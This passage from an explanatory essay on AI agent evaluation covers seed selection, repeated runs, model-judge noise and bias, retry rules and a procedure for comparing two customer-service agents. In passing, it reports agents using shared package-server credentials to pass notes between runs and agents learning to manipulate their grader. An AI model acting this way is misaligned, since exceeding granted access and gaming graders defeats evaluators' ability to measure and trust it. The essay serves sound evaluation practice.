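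The three successes in April showed that the model could complete the attack. One would have been enough, because no one can complete a 32-step network attack by guessing. Wang similarly argues that no one would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem in mathematics. For a security assessment, the fact that the model can succeed may be the most important finding, since an attacker who can retry needs only one success. Showing that a model can't complete an attack takes more evidence, because a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 26%.

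Recording partial progress gets more information from each expensive attempt. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's chart shows the lowest and highest results around these averages, but a standard deviation would be more useful for judging the gap. The 32 steps aren't independent tasks, because an agent that gets stuck at step 10 may never reach the rest.

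More attempts at the same network would not show how well the model attacks other networks, such as those with active defenders, which AISI notes its simulations lack. For its larger set of shorter cybersecurity tasks, AISI calculates error bands that cover variation between tasks and between runs of the same task. It draws a random sample of the tasks with repeats allowed, does the same with the runs of each task, and recalculates the result. It does this 1,000 times. Its estimates for long tasks still depend on only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

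### Reporting the best seed

Reporting the best score from ten runs makes a system look better than it is, typically by about 1.5 standard deviations if the scores follow a normal distribution. The best score is below a given value only if all ten scores are, which has probability F¹⁰ if each score has probability F of being below it. This equals one half when F is 0.933, so the median best score is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the distribution. The average best score is 1.54 standard deviations above it.

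With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best run is on average about 1.3 points too high when chosen from three runs, 1.7 when chosen from five, and 2.3 when chosen from ten. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best run of Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym was 2.5 points above that configuration's average, while the best run of DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent was 1.0 point above its average.

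Reporting the best run distorts a comparison most when the systems are treated differently. If a researcher reports the best of ten runs for a new agent and a single run for the old one, the new agent will appear to lead by 2.3 points on average even if the two are identical. Reporting the best of ten for both removes this advantage if their scores vary equally from run to run, but both scores still overstate the performance a user would get.

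Choosing the seeds and the number of runs beforehand prevents this. A researcher might decide to use seeds 1 to 10 and report all of them, including any with disappointing results. Before anyone sees the scores, the researcher should also set a rule for replacing runs that fail for technical reasons.

The number of runs matters because stopping when the results look favorable is another way of selecting a result. If a researcher compares two equally good agents, tests for significance after each of ten equal batches of runs, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 19% instead of 5%. A researcher who wants the option of stopping early can use a stricter threshold for each check, provided they specify this in the plan beforehand.

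Readers can detect these problems only if the researcher reports how they chose the runs. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest that each evaluation have a standard card listing the number of trials and the method of generating seeds.

### Spending a limited budget

Repeated runs take a lot of compute, and Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them difficult for groups with few processors. The two models they ran on their own hardware took about 3,500 GPU-hours for 80 runs, or about 44 GPU-hours per run of 500 tasks. At that rate, comparing two agents would take about 790 GPU-hours with nine runs each, or about 3,150 with 36 runs each.

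But many comparisons don't need this much testing. At the median level of noise, one run of each system is usually enough to detect a ten-point improvement, and two are enough for five points. Many runs are needed when a researcher wants to claim an improvement of one or two points. If that claim isn't worth the extra runs, the researcher can report the scores and say that the difference is too small to confirm.

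When the aim is to measure general ability, spending on more tasks often helps more than spending on repeat runs. For a fixed total number of attempts, the run-to-run part of the variance is the same however the evaluator divides them between tasks and repeats, but the task-sampling part shrinks with each added task. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. They assume that the task-sampling variance is five times the run-to-run variance, a higher ratio than any they measured, but with equal variances the reduction would still be 65%.

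In their test on FRAMES, GPT-5 attempted each of 50 questions 64 times, and the 95% interval for its accuracy was about ±8.5 points. Attempting all 824 questions in the benchmark four times each would have taken about the same number of attempts and narrowed the interval to about ±2.3 points. Repeating a small set of questions suited the researchers' aim of measuring variation between attempts, but someone who only wanted the accuracy should have used every question.

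This advice assumes that more tasks are available for free. Suppose preparing a new task costs c and each attempt costs a. The number of attempts per task that gives the smallest standard error for the money is

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{c}{a} \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}}$$

If a task costs $100 to write and check, an attempt costs $4, and results vary as much between tasks as between attempts at the same task (measured by variance), the best choice is five attempts per task. If the tasks already exist, it is better to try as many different tasks as possible before repeating any.

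Repeated runs matter more in a paired comparison, because pairing already removes much of the task-sampling variance. On MATH-500, Wang found that the run-to-run standard error of a paired difference was typically about twice the task-sampling standard error. The run-to-run variance is then about four times the task-sampling variance, which doubles the best number of attempts per task. This is why Wang recommends averaging runs for most controlled experiments, while Mustahsan and colleagues recommend adding tasks.

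Part of a benchmark is sometimes enough to choose between agents. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) uses published results to find the smallest share of tasks that would usually lead to the same choice as the full set. That share was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for tau-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software bugs, even 95% of the tasks left more than a quarter of the comparisons unresolved, but 35% was enough when only leads of more than ten points counted. The analysis treats the full benchmark's decision as correct, so it can't show whether the full benchmark has enough tasks.

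A few repeats can also show that further repeats aren't needed. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs, and uses disagreements between runs of the same task to calculate the width of the confidence interval. If the repeats mostly agree, the interval can be narrower. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this method gave narrower intervals than random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6% for the same 1,100 outputs.

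An evaluator can also get more tasks by using several existing benchmarks. Averaging their scores would let a small, noisy benchmark count as much as a large one, so Wang recommends combining the z-scores from paired comparisons. With k benchmarks of equal importance, the combined z-score is the sum of the individual ones divided by √k. If an agent leads another on three independent benchmarks with a z-score of 1.2 on each, the combined z-score is 3.6/√3, or 2.1, which passes the usual threshold although none of the three does alone.

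## Using isolation and repeated runs together

A comparison can pass a significance test and still be wrong, because the test accounts only for chance. An example with invented numbers shows how little repeated runs help when the evaluator is biased, and why isolation can't replace them.

### A precise score that is wrong

Suppose a system truly solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and its score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The evaluator passes all the correct work but also a fifth of the incorrect work. The expected score is 60% plus a fifth of 40%, or 68%. The table compares this evaluator with an isolated one that makes no mistakes, and gives the 95% margin for chance.

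| Evaluator | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 68 ± 2.9 | 68 ± 0.9 |
| Isolated | 60 ± 2.9 | 60 ± 0.9 |

One run with the isolated evaluator has a margin of error three times as wide as ten runs with the lenient evaluator, but its interval is around the true score, while theirs is eight points away.

A smaller bias can also outweigh the benefit of the extra runs. If b is the bias in points, the average squared error is b² + 1.5²/10 for ten biased runs and 1.5² for one unbiased run. These are equal when b is about 1.4 points, which is the bias if the evaluator passes 3.6% of the system's failures, or about one in 28.

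Isolation doesn't make up for too few runs either. Suppose a second system truly solves 58% of the tasks, and the isolated evaluator grades one run of each system. The weaker system will score higher about one time in six. With ten runs of each, this would happen about one time in 700.

### When leniency changes the winner

Now compare the first system with a rival that truly solves 50% of the tasks. If the evaluator passes a fifth of the rival's failures too, the rival scores 60% and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. In general, if the evaluator passes a share h of correct work and a share f of wrong work from both systems, then

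$$\text{measured gap} = (h - f) \times \text{true gap}$$

Equal leniency therefore makes a difference harder to detect, but it doesn't change the winner as long as the evaluator passes correct work more often than wrong work. Unequal leniency can change the winner. If the evaluator is lenient only towards the rival, both systems score 60%. If it passes 30% of the rival's failures and none of the first system's, the rival leads by 65% to 60%. With ten runs of each system, this false lead would look overwhelming, at more than seven standard errors.

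A grader may be more lenient toward one agent because of self-preference, or because only that agent has learned to manipulate it. Unequal leniency also arises between versions of an ordinary coding agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of successive configurations on 250 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Three model judges assessed the patches, and the benchmark's tests supplied the reference results. Of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, 32 had a detectable error from judging the two versions differently. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated a clear upgrade that the test results could not establish.

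The judges also accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them, possibly because a better agent's mistakes look more convincing. Using the same judge for the old and new versions of an agent therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since the judge's errors may favour the new one.

On tau-bench, one of Li's judges reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that doesn't affect the benchmark's reward. The reversal is an error only if the habit doesn't matter. If customers or the company would object to it, the reward may be too narrow.

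A developer can't reliably measure the judge's leniency once and correct all later scores, because the leniency can differ between systems. In the example where the judge is lenient only towards the rival, applying the rival's error rates to the first system's correct score of 60% changes it to (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 50%. When Li tried this kind of correction with real versions, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. People or tests therefore have to check some of the new version's own work. Tests can also reject good patches and accept bad ones, so Li's reference results may contain errors, and an independent human review of the patches is still to come.

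### When ten runs count as fewer

Runs stop being independent when something passes from one to another. An agent may leave a half-finished solution in a folder that the next run can read. A cache may return a stored reply to a repeated request, so that two runs share some of the same replies. Two agents may use the same account in a simulated shop, so that one agent's orders appear in the other's list. Houlamy and colleagues report that, before the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, agents had used a package server's shared credentials to build a message board and pass notes between runs.

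If the scores of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the formula for a panel of judges applies again, and n runs are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. With a correlation of 0.3, ten runs are equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent runs, and the equivalent number never exceeds about 3.3, however many runs are added. In the earlier example, the margin for ten runs would be ±1.8 points instead of ±0.9.

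The evaluator can't detect this from the spread of the ten scores, because whatever the runs share moves them all together and makes them look more consistent than independent runs. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation within the group would typically be about 1.25 points instead of 1.5. The usual calculation would then give a margin of ±0.8 points, less than half the correct one.

One way to detect dependence between runs is to divide them into several batches, each with its own machines, accounts and starting time. If the batch averages differ more than the variation within batches would predict, the runs in each batch share something that affects their scores. Another way is to plot the scores in run order. A steady rise may mean that later agents are using what earlier ones left behind.

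The formula corrects only the margin. If later agents copy earlier solutions, their scores are also too high, and adjusting the number of runs will not fix that. It is better to give each run a fresh environment, new accounts and an empty cache, and to block any channel between runs.

When an evaluation measures general ability, attempts at the same task are correlated even in perfectly separate environments, because some tasks are harder than others. This correlation is the ICC, which was about one half for DeepSWE-preview, so ten attempts at one task gave about as much information as single attempts at 1.8 tasks.

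### Asking the same judge again

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same work. To find out how often, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. Each judge made every comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common verdict on that question:

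$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{count of the most common verdict}}{\text{number of trials}}$$

The average was 13.6%. About half the questions were easy to judge, with an average of 2.9%, while the rest averaged 23.6%.

These comparisons weren't quite identical, because Yagubyan randomised which answer came first. A judge that always picked the first answer would be predictable, but its verdicts would split about evenly between the two answers. Some of the 13.6% may therefore reflect position bias rather than randomness. The answers were also close in quality, with average marks of 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten, so a flip often meant choosing the other of two good answers.

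Yagubyan calculates that a benchmark of 100 such comparisons would contain about 14 incorrect outcomes. This overstates the error in the total score, because the less common verdict is sometimes right and flips in opposite directions cancel. Independent flips would still give the total a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, enough to reverse a close ranking, though the figure would be lower if the flips were concentrated in a few questions.

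Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Another option is a majority vote, which with 11 trials matched the result of all 50 about 95% of the time. The vote shows which answer the judge tends to prefer, which may not be the better one.

*MiroEval* (2026), the developer MiroMind's benchmark of research reports, found its judge much steadier. Across three runs of the judge on the tasks that include images or documents, each system's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the ranking never changed. Averaging over many tasks and criteria hides most of the changes in individual marks, and most of the systems were more than a point apart. The closest two in the published results were only 0.3 points apart, so the identical rankings were probably also partly due to luck.

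A stable ranking doesn't show that the judge is fair. MiroMind's own system came first, and a judge biased towards its style would favour it in all three runs. Better evidence of fairness comes from a small study in which five experts ranked ten systems on five questions and agreed with the benchmark about the top three.

### Changing the judge

Replacing the judge usually affects scores more than rerunning it. When *MiroEval* used Gemini as the judge on the text-only tasks, overall scores rose by 13 to 17 points, although the ranking stayed the same. *RubricAtlas* (2026) had two judges grade 989 research reports, and the second scored them 8.0 points lower on average. Of 36 pairs of agents that were more than a point apart under the first judge, only one changed order under the second.

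Stanford AIMS Lab explains this pattern by noting that a judge that generally gives high marks raises the scores but doesn't change their order. Leaderboard rankings can therefore stay the same, but a claim such as "the agent meets our 75-point standard" may depend entirely on which judge the evaluator picked.

However, changing the judge can also change the order. In *CyclicJudge*, five judges graded five models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and four of the models came first or tied for first under at least one judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) asked ten models to mark answers as right or wrong. A more detailed prompt reduced leniency by up to 28.9 percentage points, and changing the judge model shifted it by up to 56.1. Overall accuracy rarely changed much, so a judge's accuracy on a test set may be a poor guide to its leniency.

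*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports that the variance between different judges was about 13 times the variance between repeats of one judge. An evaluator who grades everything twice with the same judge and finds close agreement has therefore checked only the smaller source of error.

A judge's marks can also depend on one another when it marks several items in sequence, because earlier items and marks can affect later ones. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) recommends shuffling the items in each batch and using a statistical model that allows for this dependence. Grading each item in a new conversation avoids the problem but costs more, because the judge has to read the instructions every time.

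### Separating the two sources of variation

A crossed design separates the judge's variation from the system's. The evaluator runs the system several times and saves everything it produces. Every judge then grades every saved run, several times if its grading is random.

Evaluators can separate three sources of variation by comparing marks. Repeated marks from one judge on one saved run show the judge's randomness. Marks from different judges on the same run show how much their standards differ. Marks from the same judge on different runs show how much the system varies, once the evaluator has subtracted the judge's randomness.

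With R system runs, each graded J times by one judge, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{system}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{RJ}$$

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs of the system and 0.9 points across the judge's gradings of the same run. Grading one run three times gives a standard error of 1.3 points, while grading three runs once each gives 0.9. Both need three gradings, so new runs are the better choice unless they cost much more than grading.

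*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, measured both sources of variation. Three complete reruns of the agent gave standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Three gradings of the same saved attempts gave 0.95 and 0.79. A complete rerun would normally include the judge's randomness, so scores should vary at least as much across reruns as across regradings, but for Kimi 2.6 they varied less. The two experiments used different settings, at least for GPT-5.4, but the simplest explanation is that three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well.

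*EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, attributed 40.4% to 80.4% of the variance in its judge-graded measures to differences between repeated conversations, and 5.5% to 37.5% to the judge's randomness. It concludes that the judge contributes little, which is fair at 5.5% but not at 37.5%.

*CyclicJudge* included different judges, and its measurements show that extra runs can achieve little. The table applies the paper's formula to the marks out of ten that Qwen 2.5 7B received for its MT-Bench answers. The calculation assumes that the evaluator picks judges at random from the panel of five.

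| Answers per question | Judges | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.14 |

Collecting ten times as many answers reduces the standard deviation by only about 1%, because nearly all of it comes from the choice of judge. Using five judges reduces it by more than 80%. These figures don't account for mistakes that all five judges share.

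### Current guidance and practice

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance recommending both safeguards. To measure random variation, evaluators should run several trials of each test item, calculate how many items they need and report the uncertainty. To guard against wrong verdicts, they should check a model judge against human judgements on a representative sample, turn off internet access that the test doesn't need, and scan the transcripts for cheating. The guidance sets no minimum number of trials and leaves evaluators to balance the number against their budget. It doesn't fully cover agents, although the network notes that many of the practices apply to them.

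The guidance describes tuning prompts on the items used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing a benchmark into a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. This protects the score from bias due to tuning, but scoring fewer items makes it less precise. If DeepSWE-preview attempted only 100 of its 500 tasks, the standard error for general ability would rise from 2.1 points to 4.8. According to a footnote, the size of each set matters more than the percentages, so an evaluator with a large benchmark can keep far more than 30% for the final score.

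The guidance also says evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders for the systems they compare. This is necessary, but Li's results show it isn't enough, because the same judge can be more lenient towards one system than another.

Published benchmarks often report three runs, but they differ in what they repeat. *MiroEval* repeated the judge on one set of reports. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), which gives vision models tools and a memory, repeated the system and kept the scorers fixed. A different seed for each run controlled the main model's sampling and the random parts of the harness, such as the model calls inside its tools. The smaller system gained 11.2 points over the plain model, about 29 times the combined standard deviation. Three runs give only a rough standard deviation, but chance variation between runs can't explain a gain that large, although a scorer that favoured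 the new system could.

### Which failed runs to repeat

Some attempts fail because the equipment is faulty, and counting them would measure the equipment instead of the system. But a loose rule for retrying attempts gives the system extra chances. A system with a 60% chance of solving each task would score 84% if the evaluator retried every failure once.

Trashchenkov's benchmark retries only infrastructure failures. It records how many attempts each result took and why earlier attempts failed, and it reports scores with and without retries. The table extends the retry rule to other common cases.

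| What went wrong | What to do |
|---|---|
| The provider dropped the connection, or the usage quota ran out | Retry from a clean start |
| The container software failed | Retry from a clean start |
| The agent gave a wrong, empty or malformed answer | Count a failure |
| The agent used up its allowed steps or tokens | Count a failure |
| The agent's code crashed the test environment | Count a failure |
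| The judge's reply contained no readable verdict | Ask again about the same saved work |

Evaluations differ in how they treat failed requests and unfinished runs. *OpenVLHarness* counts a request as wrong if it still fails after its retries. This counts some service faults against the system being tested, but prevents researchers from choosing which failures to exclude. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) doesn't score runs that don't finish, for example because they run out of budget, and excludes them from its analysis of variance. That is reasonable for studying how scores vary, but a success rate calculated this way would overstate the performance of an agent that often runs out of budget.

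The same paper calculates the variance among only the runs that beat a trivial score by a clear margin. Selecting runs by their outcome can bias the result, so the paper reports the variance with and without this selection.

Timeouts are the hardest case, since either the agent or a slow server may have caused them. The evaluator can set the limit in steps or tokens instead of minutes, or use server logs to decide which was the cause. Whoever decides should not know the score or which system made the attempt. Otherwise, they may look harder for a technical excuse when a favoured system does badly.

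### A procedure for a combined evaluation

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new customer-service agent is better than its current one. It could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the claim and the smallest difference that matters. Here, the claim is that the new agent resolves more of a fixed set of 500 requests, and a difference of less than two points would not justify switching. This concerns two existing agents and a fixed set of tasks, so it requires repeated runs but no retraining.

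2. Choose the evaluator and separate it from both agents. Where a database can show whether an agent resolved the request, a program outside the agents' environment should compare the final records with the expected ones. For the tone of a reply, use a judge from a model family that neither agent uses. Start a new conversation for each reply, and include the company's requirements but not the agent's name.

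3. Test everything on other requests. A small trial can reveal broken tools, faulty tests and unclear instructions, and people can check whether the judge applies the rubric as intended. These results don't count towards the final score.

4. Freeze the agents and the evaluator. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge by its model checkpoint, chat template, rubric, sampling settings, serving software and the program that reads its verdicts. If any of these changes, the company has a new judge and needs to repeat the checks.

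5. Fix the number of runs, the seeds and the retry rule before seeing any results. If the trial suggests a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference.

6. Start every run with a fresh environment, new accounts and an empty cache. Alternate between the agents instead of finishing one first, so that a slow server or a change by the provider is likely to affect both. Save all the work, and retry only infrastructure failures.

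7. Grade the saved work in random order, and have the judge grade part of it several times. If its marks vary enough to affect the comparison, use the average of several marks for every reply.

8. Have people grade a random sample of both agents' final work, including work that the evaluator passed. The sample has to be large enough for the claim. If the evaluator passes 20 of 100 replies that people consider wrong, its estimated leniency has a standard error of 4 points. For an agent that fails 40% of requests, this adds 1.6 points of uncertainty to the corrected score, which further runs can't reduce. A two-point claim that depends on a model judge may therefore need thousands of human grades, and a claim about a larger difference may be more realistic.

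9. Read transcripts from both agents, especially surprising successes and failures. If a test is faulty, repair it and regrade all the saved work. If an agent found the answers, close the gap and have both agents repeat the affected tasks in every run.

10. Publish the score of every run, the results for each task, and the average difference with its margin. Include the settings, the seeds, the number of retries and the reasons for them, the scores without retries, and how often people disagreed with the evaluator about each agent.
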